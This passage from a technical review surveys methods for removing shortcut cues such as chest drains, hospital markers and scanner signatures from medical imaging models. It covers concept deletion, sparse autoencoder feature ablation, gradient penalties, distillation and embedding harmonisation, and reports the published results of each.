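*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the deleted information, and the model may have relied on the deleted concept so heavily that it never learned to use the others properly.

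Suppose a model adds 3 points for "chest drain", 1 for "tube or wire" and 0.5 for "visible lung edge", and reports a collapsed lung when the total exceeds 0.8. After an expert deletes "chest drain", a healthy patient with a drain still scores 1 from "tube or wire" and gets a false alarm. An untreated patient with a collapsed lung and a visible lung edge scores 0.5, so the model still misses the collapse.

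Six people deleted the concepts they considered spurious from two kinds of model trained on Waterbirds. With roughly 100 to 200 concepts, worst-group accuracy rose slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%. With roughly 10 to 30, it fell from 25.8% to 13.9% on average and varied widely between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the smaller model had few other concepts to rely on. They also tried skin images, with a language model choosing the deletions, but the original AUROC of 0.39 was worse than guessing, so the small average change after deletion is little evidence of whether deletion helps.

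After a shortcut feature is deleted, ordinary retraining can lead the model to rely on a related one. One model had used "forest" and "tree" to recognise land birds. After these were deleted and the model was retrained on the same data, it used "bamboo" instead. Enouen and Galhotra got the largest improvements when they also reweighted the training images to weaken the link between background and bird.

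Switching off SAE features carries the same risks, because the classifier that follows keeps its old weights and other features may also encode the cue. SAE features can instead guide further training. Fel and colleagues, for example, penalised a model for relying on SAE features that a language model had rated as spurious.

### Whether the features are stable and have any effect

Training an SAE from different random starting weights can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of a language model, changing only the starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

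For editing, it matters whether switching off matching features has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two general-purpose image encoders. Li paired each feature with the one pointing most nearly the same way in another SAE, switched off each in turn and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The share of pairs that passed was 12%, 41% or 70%, depending on the encoder, layer and SAE size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled them as a control.

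A developer therefore can't use the number of a "ruler feature" in one SAE to find it in another, which may not have an equivalent feature at all. The effect of muting a group of features can be more stable than the individual features. Ahsan and colleagues retrained their SAE from three random starts, choosing and muting a new group of features each time, and ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on skin images varied by only a few tenths of a point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Unstable features often divide up the same small set of directions differently in each SAE, so a group can cover those directions even when no single feature recurs.

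An SAE feature can also point in the right direction but stay inactive when the true feature is present, so switching it off has no effect. In Bal's toy model, where the true features are known, 22 SAE features pointed almost exactly along true ones. Two of the 22 failed in this way in a well-trained SAE, and 17 of the 22 did in a badly trained one. A small check on the language model GPT-2 found one such case among seven.

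Conversely, a feature may look like a shortcut without affecting the diagnosis. Nakka found a feature in the mammography model that responds to the background of the image, and took it as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding information. But the feature was active whether or not the breast had suspicious calcifications, so it may not help the model tell these cases apart. Nakka switched features off only in groups, and so did not measure the effect of this one alone.

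Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a more basic reason to doubt that SAEs find a model's true features. They built SAEs in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activity stayed random, and these did about as well as fully trained ones on common tests. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, against 0.72. On artificial data, most of the SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

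Muting features can still reduce a model's reliance on a patch, even if those features are not the model's real building blocks. But neither a convincing label nor an accurate reconstruction is evidence that the edit works. The edit still has to be tested on images with and without the cue.

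## Does it help to retrain the model against its own shortcut direction?

Projection and muting leave the model's later weights unchanged. Further training with a penalty for responding to the cue can teach the model to use other evidence instead of the shortcut.

### What the penalty does to the weights

The developer picks a layer, estimates the shortcut direction *v* there, and trains the later layers to minimise

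diagnosis error + λ × (∇*s*(*a*)·*v*)²

Here *s* is the model's score, and the gradient ∇*s*(*a*) contains the score's rate of change with respect to each entry of the activation *a*. Multiplying the gradient by *v* gives the slope of the score along the shortcut direction. Squaring the slope penalises rises and falls equally, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier toy layer, the model's last step was a weighted sum with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the gradient of the score is those same weights. The score's slope along the drain's direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), is 0.7. A drain moves the activation 5 units in that direction, which raises the score by 3.5. Training on the penalty alone would subtract a small multiple of the drain's direction from the weights at each step, until they reached (1, 0.08, −0.06), where the slope is zero. The example radiograph would then score 1.84 with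 or without the drain, as it did after projection.

Including the diagnosis error changes the results. If the first entry responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, training can raise its weight above 1 to make up for the lost drain signal.

When the later layers are non-linear, the slope varies from image to image. A slope of zero only guarantees that a very small change in the activation has no effect, and a drain in the image can change the activation by much more.

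RRR, the older method from the earlier comparison, penalises the slope of the model's output with respect to the image's pixels, so someone has to outline the cue in every affected image. When the cue covers the whole image, as brightness does, RRR also penalises the model for responding to the disease.

### Hand radiographs and skin photographs

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues introduced the penalty along a direction in *From Hope to Safety* (2024) and named it RR-ClArC. They freeze every layer up to the one where they estimated the direction, as in fine-tuning after a projection. The method needs only a label for whether each image contains the cue. On one network, it lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR.

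For their medical tests, they inserted a cue into the training images of only one class. In hand radiographs, which the model uses to estimate a child's bone age, the cue was extra brightness. In ISIC skin photographs, it was a message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which people can hardly see. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images, then on test images that all contain the cue.

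| Images and network | No correction | RRR | P-ClArC (projection) | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, VGG16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hands, ResNet18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Hands, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
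| Skin, ResNet18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in all six cases, and it avoided the collapses that projection caused in EfficientNet. It also beat projection in the ResNet50 comparison described earlier. Where projection already worked well, as on hand radiographs with VGG16, RR-ClArC was barely better.

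However, the correction lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points for EfficientNet on skin photographs and by 4 points for ResNet18 on hand radiographs. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss of this kind. The penalty also doesn't always eliminate reliance on the shortcut, since VGG16 still lost 17 points when the hidden message appeared in skin photographs.

The result depends on how the shortcut direction is computed and on the penalty strength λ. Pattern-based directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average shift the cue caused, while classifier-based directions stayed below 0.6. Penalising the pattern-based directions also gave the highest accuracy on images with the cue. Raising λ improved this accuracy up to a point, after which the penalty damaged the model.

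RR-ClArC can also correct a single diagnosis, which P-ClArC cannot do. The developer gives each diagnosis a weight *m*ᵢ and penalises the slope of the weighted sum of the scores. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 confines the correction to that diagnosis. To correct all diagnoses, Dreyer and colleagues draw each weight at random as 1 or −1 for every image. If all the weights were 1, a rise in one score could cancel a fall in another and leave both unpenalised, but random signs prevent this on average.

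In a test on everyday photographs, a timestamp had become a shortcut for a species of fish. Applying the targeted penalty to that class left the model able to recognise digital clocks, while projection made it worse at recognising them.

### Training when every collapsed lung has a drain

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, call this kind of training reliance shaping. Their simplest penalty is the squared slope. Another, called Gradient × Input, first multiplies the slope by the activation's position along the direction. A version called Shuffle replaces that position with another image's and penalises the resulting change in score. This captures the effect of larger steps than the slope does.

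On the perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, ordinary training of the whole model reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and adding the penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. Fel and colleagues re-estimated the background's direction every 100 steps because it can change when the earlier layers are also trained.

With a frozen encoder, erasing the background's direction worked about as well as penalising it. But after erasure, the original detector could no longer identify an image's background. The penalties left the background detectable, which helps developers who want to keep monitoring it.

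For their medical test, Fel and colleagues took 1,152 training radiographs from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither. RAD-DINO, an encoder for radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. The encoder stayed frozen, so training adjusted only the weights in a weighted sum of those numbers. The test set contained 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of presence or absence of a collapsed lung and a drain.

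#### Letting a language model choose the cues

Developers often don't know in advance which cues to penalise. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the rest. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five radiographs on which it was strongest, with the active regions highlighted, then described the feature and rated it from 0 to 10. The model had no drain labels and no information about whether the feature was associated with a collapsed lung or with its absence.

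Two prompts selected different but overlapping sets of features. The first included the fact that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain, and the question of how specifically a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It selected 24 features. The second did not mention drains and included only the question of whether a feature was a cue that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. It selected 38 features, including 18 of the first 24. Besides drains, the cues marked by these 38 features included heart-monitor leads, text at the top of the image and padding along its border.

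Fel and colleagues then used the selected features to label other images, scoring each of the 600 balanced radiographs described earlier by how strongly the features responded to it. Among images with the same diagnosis, they paired the top 40% with the bottom 40% and discarded the rest. The average difference within the 240 pairs gave one direction to penalise, and the main ways the pairs varied around that average gave further directions.

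A variation on the toy layer shows why several directions can work better than one, as eight did here. Suppose a drain on the left side shifts the activation by (0, 3, 4) and one on the right side shifts it by (0, 3, −4). The average shift is (0, 3, 0). A model with weights (1, 0, 0.5) has no slope along that average, so it incurs no penalty, even though a drain on the left raises its score by 2 and one on the right lowers it by 2. The two shifts differ from their average only in the third entry, so adding that direction to the penalty also penalizes the model's remaining reliance on the drain.

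The eight directions may also have covered separate cues, such as other tubes or image borders. Together they did capture the average drain. The direction that Fel and colleagues estimated from drain labels kept 98% of its length when projected onto the space that the eight directions span.

The gain may not come from removing the shortcut. The two images in a pair came from different patients, so some of the extra directions may reflect anatomy or disease severity. Penalising them could still help by keeping 768 weights from fitting chance patterns in 1,152 images. Penalising eight directions that vary just as much but are unrelated to drains would help separate this effect from that of removing the shortcut.

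#### What a score of 56% can support

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same weighted sum was trained on data balanced for drain and disease. The penalties closed most of that gap when they used a single direction estimated from drain labels, and so did methods that erase that direction. Several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the sets of directions derived from the language model's choices.

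These figures are very uncertain because each test group had only 25 patients. An accuracy of 56% is 14 correct out of 25, which has a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%. The gap between ordinary and balanced training is about six patients in one group, and a shaped model could beat the balanced one by classifying one or two more patients correctly. Fel and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not the uncertainty from testing the same few patients.

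Taking the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A model that was right for 65% of patients in every group would average a worst-group accuracy of about 55% in a test of this size. The balanced model's true worst-group accuracy may therefore be higher than 56%, but it is still a weak reference. Random guessing is right half the time, so matching the balanced model does not make a model fit for screening.

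The low score could be due to the cut-off between "collapsed" and "not collapsed". A model can rank patients fairly well and still miss half of one group if the cut-off suits the other groups better. The frozen encoder, or averaging its output over the whole image, could also lose the signs of small collapses.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* provides evidence that frozen encoders can do better. It also used CheXpert, but with drains in 75% of the images showing a collapsed lung and 25% of the others. With an encoder called MedImageInsight, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.64 for patients who had a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. A different penalty, on the gap between the average scores of patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis, raised this to 0.89. For patients who had both or neither, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.77.

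Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without a drain also reached 0.89 without retraining, but it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. That test set also had only 100 images, and the encoder and measure differ from those of Fel and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Both remedies also need training or validation images in which the shortcut fails, and there are none when the confounding is perfect.

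Reliance shaping only partly avoided this need. The language model was not given any drain labels, but the 600 radiographs used to estimate the directions were balanced for drains, which required labels and many exceptions. Fel and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on another 100 labelled patients to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions.

The experiment is encouraging evidence that a language model can pick out plausible shortcuts and that using several directions can work better than using one. It provides little evidence that penalising a direction is better than erasing it, because the two are nearly equivalent with a frozen encoder and a weighted sum.

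### Pulling the model towards signs of the disease

Instead of penalising a known shortcut, a developer can reward the model for representing known signs of the disease. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, call their version LCRReg. It minimises

diagnosis error + α × (1 − cosine similarity of *a* and *a*_C)

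where *a*_C is the part of the activation that lies along the directions of the chosen medical signs. The second term is zero when the activation consists of nothing else.

They applied it to diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They used microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, as the sign. Retinal photographs often show several kinds of damage at once, so they made their own examples by cutting microaneurysms out of annotated photographs and pasting them onto healthy retinas. For the comparison images, they pasted in healthy tissue instead, so that traces of pasting would not distinguish the two sets. They made 128 pairs. The main training images did not need labels for microaneurysms.

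Corbetta and colleagues tested LCRReg by adding visual markers that matched the diagnosis to the training images, then swapping the markers between the classes in the test images. Tuning LCRReg on validation images with the original markers barely improved robustness, because the settings that scored best let the model use the markers. The same can easily happen to any developer who tunes a correction on data containing the shortcut. They got much better results with a strong penalty chosen in an experiment on artificial shapes.

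LCRReg helped only slightly on photographs from elsewhere, raising average balanced accuracy across five outside datasets from 57.2% to 58.3%, where guessing gives 50%. On the dataset used for training, accuracy was 96.8% without LCRReg and 94.7% with it. Without LCRReg, accuracy was nearly 40 points lower on the outside datasets, and the method recovered about one of those points. The effect was also minimal in ResNet152, the largest network tested.

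An advantage of LCRReg is that it doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it also doesn't prevent the model from using one. A marker that accompanies the disease could shift the activation along the microaneurysm direction, so the model could satisfy the penalty while still using the marker.

### Copying a teacher trained without the shortcut

In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, then uses it to guide a student training on a larger set with the shortcut. Like the penalties above, this method acts on the model's internal layers, but it doesn't target any direction.

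They attach a small classifier to each of several layers in both networks. The student then minimises

diagnosis error + Σ *D*(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the disease probabilities at layer *i* of the student and the teacher, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The sum also includes the final output. After each pass through the data, they update the student's small classifiers while holding the rest of the network fixed.

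The method compares several layers because shortcuts appear at different depths. When Boland and colleagues added faint noise to every image with the disease, the network became overconfident in its earliest layers. When they added a small square instead, the overconfidence mostly appeared in later layers. If the student matches the teacher only at the final layer, it can still use the shortcut to reach similar outputs.

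Retraining against the shortcut direction was tested on collapsed lungs in CheXpert and malignant lesions in ISIC, with a cue that perfectly matched the diagnosis in the student's training data. The table gives AUROC on test images in which the cue was equally common in both classes.

| Training | Chest, noise | Chest, fixed square | Chest, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
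|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On images without the cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary, with the cue | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Teacher at the final output only | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Teacher at five inner layers as well | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Guiding the student at its inner layers made it perform similarly to a network that had never trained on the cue. On radiographs from a different hospital, the student scored 0.73 to 0.76 and the other network scored 0.74. Noise in chest images was the hardest case. The student's sensitivity still differed by 38 percentage points depending on whether the noise was present, compared with 100 points after ordinary training.

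Part of the gain does not require a teacher trained on the disease. Boland and colleagues also trained a network without a teacher, penalising confident predictions at its inner layers. On the chest images, this raised AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.68. A teacher trained only on everyday photographs did about as well, so the rest of the gain comes from using a teacher trained on clean medical images.

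The main comparison leaves out the teacher's own scores, which matter because a hospital could use the teacher instead of the student. The teacher in these experiments trained on 20% of the images, or about 580 radiographs. A teacher trained on 5% (56 photographs for skin) still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the cue, but the results were worse than with 20%.

Clean images were easy to get because Boland and colleagues had added the cues themselves. To train such a teacher for chest drains, a hospital would have to find radiographs of patients with a collapsed lung taken before the drain was inserted. It could also use those images to rebalance the training data directly.

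## Can scanner and hospital signatures be removed when they pervade the whole image?

The edits described so far mostly depend on comparing images that contain a cue with images that don't. But every image carries the signature of some scanner or laboratory, so a developer can only compare one signature with another, and the patients in the two sets of images may differ too. Most of the evidence on removing these signatures comes from digital pathology.

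### How a laboratory marks every part of a slide

A pathology laboratory preserves tissue in chemicals, cuts it into thin slices and stains them, usually with a purple and a pink dye. A scanner then photographs each slide at high magnification. The image is too large for most models to process at once, so software cuts it into thousands of small patches. A foundation model turns each patch into an embedding, and a smaller model combines the embeddings into a diagnosis.

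Every step in producing a histopathology image can leave traces in it. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* lists differences in preservation, staining, scanner type, resolution and image processing. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, add that a scanner's optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast, and its software alters the image, for example by compressing it. These traces appear in every patch, so nobody can crop them out as they could a hospital's text marker.

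Stain normalisation standardises the colours of an image before the model processes it. But *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that hospital signatures remain after this step. They dominated the distances between embeddings and appeared in several of the main directions along which embeddings vary.

Radiology has the same problem. In CT and MRI, software computes the whole image from raw measurements, so its settings can affect every point. For X-rays, *Learning to Harmonize Cross-Vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* found that linear adjustments cannot remove the differences between images from different manufacturers' machines. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examined two foundation models for scans of brain activity and found that differences between batches of data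 often outweighed the information about diagnosis.

### Measuring the signature by a patch's neighbours

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly hospitals shape the embeddings. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, and then calculated a robustness index:

*R* = (neighbours with the same disease or tissue type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

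Both counts run over all patches. A value below 1 means that neighbours share a hospital more often than they share a biological class.

They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five sources of tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of the older model it was meant to improve on. A linear classifier identified the hospital from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

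De Jong and colleagues tested whether the signature caused errors by assigning each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. They then looked at the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If hospitals made no difference, a fifth of these would come from the patch's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. However, a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot ignore part of an embedding, so a classifier with trained weights could rely on the hospital less.

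Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Their benchmark, PathoROB, uses a stricter index:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. Suppose that 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its class and its hospital, 5 share only its class, 12 share only its hospital and 3 share neither. The first index is 35/42, or 0.83, because the 30 neighbours that share both are counted in both the numerator and the denominator. The stricter index leaves them out and divides SO by SO + OS, which gives 5/17, or 0.29.

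All 20 models scored below the ideal value of 1, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives their range as 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

Models trained on more data tended to do better on PathoROB, with a correlation of 0.69. But *Scanner-induced domain shifts undermine the robustness of pathology foundation models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found no simple relationship between robustness to the scanner and a model's size, age or amount of training data. The two results are compatible because the scanner is only one of the differences between hospitals.

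### Subtracting each hospital's average

ComBat, a statistical method first used on gene-expression data, is a standard way to correct such differences. It takes the embeddings and a label for the hospital that each one came from. For every entry of the embedding, it estimates how far the hospital shifts the values (*γ*) and how much it stretches them (*δ*). In simplified form, the corrected entry is

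*a*′ = (*a* − *m* − *γ*)/*δ* + *m*

where *m* is the value expected for that kind of patient across all hospitals. The foundation model itself stays unchanged.

Hospitals also differ in their patients, which makes their signatures harder to remove. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 10 units higher for tumour than for normal tissue, and hospital A's staining adds 5 units to every patch. Tumour patches then have values of 15 at hospital A and 10 at hospital B, while normal patches have 5 and 0. If both hospitals have both kinds of tissue, the lowest tumour value is 5 units above the highest normal one. The table shows this gap before and after a developer subtracts each hospital's average.

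| Tumour patches at A / at B | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 80% / 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 100% / 0% | 15 | 0 |

When both hospitals have the same mix of patients, the subtraction removes exactly the effect of the staining. With an 80/20 split, the hospitals' averages differ by 11 units, of which 6 come from the disease, and the correction does more harm than good. When all the tumours come from A and all the normal tissue from B, the staining widens the gap between tumour and normal tissue to 15 units, but the subtraction gives every patch the same value.

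ComBat can take the diagnosis into account by estimating the hospital's effect among patients with the same disease. In the example, this would work for the first two rows but not the third, where the hospitals have no diagnosis in common. This adjustment also misses differences that the labels don't record. If hospital A treats more advanced cancers, for instance, part of what looks like its signature is the stage of the disease.

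*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat with six pathology models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches. ComBat lowered a combined score for diagnostic accuracy and robustness in 34 of the 48 cases and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. The combined score doesn't show how much of the change came from accuracy and how much from robustness.

Kömen and colleagues had more success, considerably reducing diagnostic errors with corrections applied after training. However, even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals. The better result may be partly because PathoROB uses datasets balanced between hospitals and classes, as in the first row of the table.

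A developer can also project out the directions along which scanners differ most. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) did this for images of blood cells, removing three directions and retraining a linear classifier. Performance on other scanners rose by 0.13 to 0.15 for three general-purpose encoders, so their classifiers had evidently relied on the scanner. It rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, a family of models made for blood cells, and hardly at all for BiomedCLIP. The scanner directions contained only 3% to 16% of the variation that distinguishes cell types, so removing them discarded little of the information needed for classification. Removal may discard more where scanner differences overlap more with signs of disease.

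#### Mistaking a new scanner for different patients

In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) show that the same confusion can affect the cut-off between positive and negative results. They trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer and tested them on a scanner absent from the training data. The networks still ranked the cells well, but the old cut-off no longer suited the scores. On one scanner, a network labelled 21% of the cells as dividing when 35% were. Standard methods for estimating the share of positives gave 4% to 9%, because they treated the lower scores as a change in the cells.

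For one network, keeping the share of positives the same as on the old scanners worked about as well as the best correction, but only while the true share stayed similar. The method failed when Gao and colleagues changed the true share to 20% or 60%. They did better by adding one number to all the scores, chosen so that the small network's predictions matched a foundation model's on the same cells. In one network this raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, as high as the F1 from a cut-off chosen with the correct labels. This method doesn't change the embeddings or need labels from the new scanner, but it needs a foundation model that works well on images from that scanner.

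### Learning the correction from rescanned slides

If a laboratory scans the same glass slide on two machines, the patient and the tissue are identical, so any systematic difference between the images comes from the scanning. This lets developers estimate a scanner's signature without confusing it with the disease. Rescanning can't isolate the effects of preservation or staining, which are the same in both scans.

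FEATMAP uses paired embeddings of this kind to learn a transformation from one scanner's embeddings to a common form. The University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* reports that this improved performance on later tasks for pathology scanners and for MRI machines of different field strengths. It gives no figures, so the effect on diagnostic accuracy is hard to judge.

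Post-hoc shrinkage finds the directions *u*ᵢ along which paired scans differ most and reduces each embedding's component along them:

*a*′ = *a* − Σ *s*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ·*a*), with each *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1

Setting every *s*ᵢ to 1 would make this a projection. Smaller values leave some of the signature in place but preserve more of any medical information that shares those directions.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) estimates the correction for a new slide partly from the slide itself, which needs only one scan. To correct one region, the method takes nine other regions of the slide and finds similar tissue in a stored collection from a reference scanner. It calculates the median difference between the regions and their matches along the scanner's directions. A linear map, fitted beforehand on paired scans, converts this median into a predicted shift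 for the region. The method then subtracts a blend of the median and the predicted shift.

Hou and Huang compared these approaches on 48 slides, each scanned on five scanners, using their own versions of the simpler approaches. The table shows how much closer each correction brought an embedding to the reference scanner's embedding of the same region. "New" means the method had no training data from that scanner.

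| Correction | Prost40M, known scanner | Prost40M, new | DistillPath, known | DistillPath, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average shift | 39% | 15% | 21% | 10% |
| Learned linear map | 48% | 29% | 18% | 12% |
| Shrinkage | 29% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| One-slide calibration | 39% | 26% | 21% | 16% |

Even the best correction removed less than half of the distance. One-slide calibration performed consistently, but a simpler method matched or beat it in every column. The calibration kept most of its benefit when the nine regions came from a different slide on the same scanner, since using the same slide accounted for only 6% to 9% of the reduction.

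These figures do not measure diagnostic accuracy, because the dataset has no diagnoses. A correction could reduce the distance to zero by giving every region the same embedding, which would make diagnosis impossible. That did not happen here. With Prost40M, the share of regions whose nearest match on the reference scanner was the same piece of tissue rose from 93.9% to 99.7%. Hou and Huang also planned to test the grading of prostate biopsies, but they needed ten patients who met the requirements for fitting the correction and had at most six.

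### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Carloni and colleagues, at the medical AI company Lunit, use rescanned slides during training instead. Their method, ScanGen, adds a small network *h* after the frozen foundation model and trains it together with the diagnostic classifier. Besides the usual diagnosis error, it minimises

(1 − α) × *d*(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, *r* − *d*(different specimens, same scanner))²

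where *d* is the distance between two outputs of *h*. The first term pulls scans of the same tissue together. The second pushes different specimens at least a distance *r* apart, so that the network can't satisfy the first by making everything identical.

They tested ScanGen on predicting mutations in EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer. They had 323 specimens, each scanned on six machines, and kept 224 for testing. The table shows AUROC and the variation between scanners, which is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores divided by the absolute value of their mean.

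| Foundation model | AUROC without ScanGen | AUROC with it | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

ScanGen reduced the variation between scanners for every model, though only slightly for GigaPath, and didn't lower AUROC. The measure of variation is imperfect, because adding the same number to every score changes it even though the scanners agree no better. It also doesn't show how many patients would get a different result on another machine. Training on a varied set of scanners helped most, while two similar machines from one manufacturer added little.

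ScanGen must be retrained for each diagnostic task. A more recent method, SPECTRA, adapts the foundation model itself, so developers can reuse it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained it on tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines, keeping three of the stains and two of the scanners for testing. Given a patch, the model has to find the same location among 900 patches that all share a different stain and scanner. The model can't use the signature to choose, because all the candidates have the same one. Training adjusts small add-on matrices that amount to less than 5% of the model's weights.

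SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.84, and the other six ended between 0.89 and 0.91. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. More convincingly, average AUROC across 38 classification tasks from a separate cancer collection rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. However, the predicted probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven models.

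The main loss was on a classification task built from TCGA images, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. In TCGA, each code for a source of tissue stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source can infer the cancer. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from a shortcut, but SPECTRA may also have removed real biological information, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. One reason to suspect the second is that patches with different stains came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells. Training the model to treat these patches as identical could teach it to ignore small but real differences.

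In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report a similar average gain, from 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models, and observed no trade-off. As of September 2026 they had not described their training data or objective, so other researchers could not yet check how they achieved the gain.

### Passing the image through words

In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present GLMP, a method that replaces the usual embedding with one made from text. Virchow2 first groups similar patches within a slide. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes the cells and tissue in each group, with instructions to leave out stain colour and brightness. A text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and each patch receives a weighted average of these vectors.

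On a dataset from two Dutch hospitals, a linear classifier identified the hospital with 62% accuracy from GLMP's embeddings and almost 100% accuracy from those of ordinary pathology models. Guessing gives 50%. Asking the language model to also mention staining made the hospital much easier to identify, which supports the idea that the text acts as a filter.

In the hardest test, all the normal tissue in the training data came from one hospital and all the tumour tissue from the other, and the test data reversed this. The ordinary models' AUROC fell to nearly zero, as it would for a model that relied entirely on the hospital. Stain normalisation helped only partly. GLMP's performance remained nearly perfect. It did deteriorate on lung cancer images from three hospitals, but GLMP was the only model whose AUROC stayed above 0.5.

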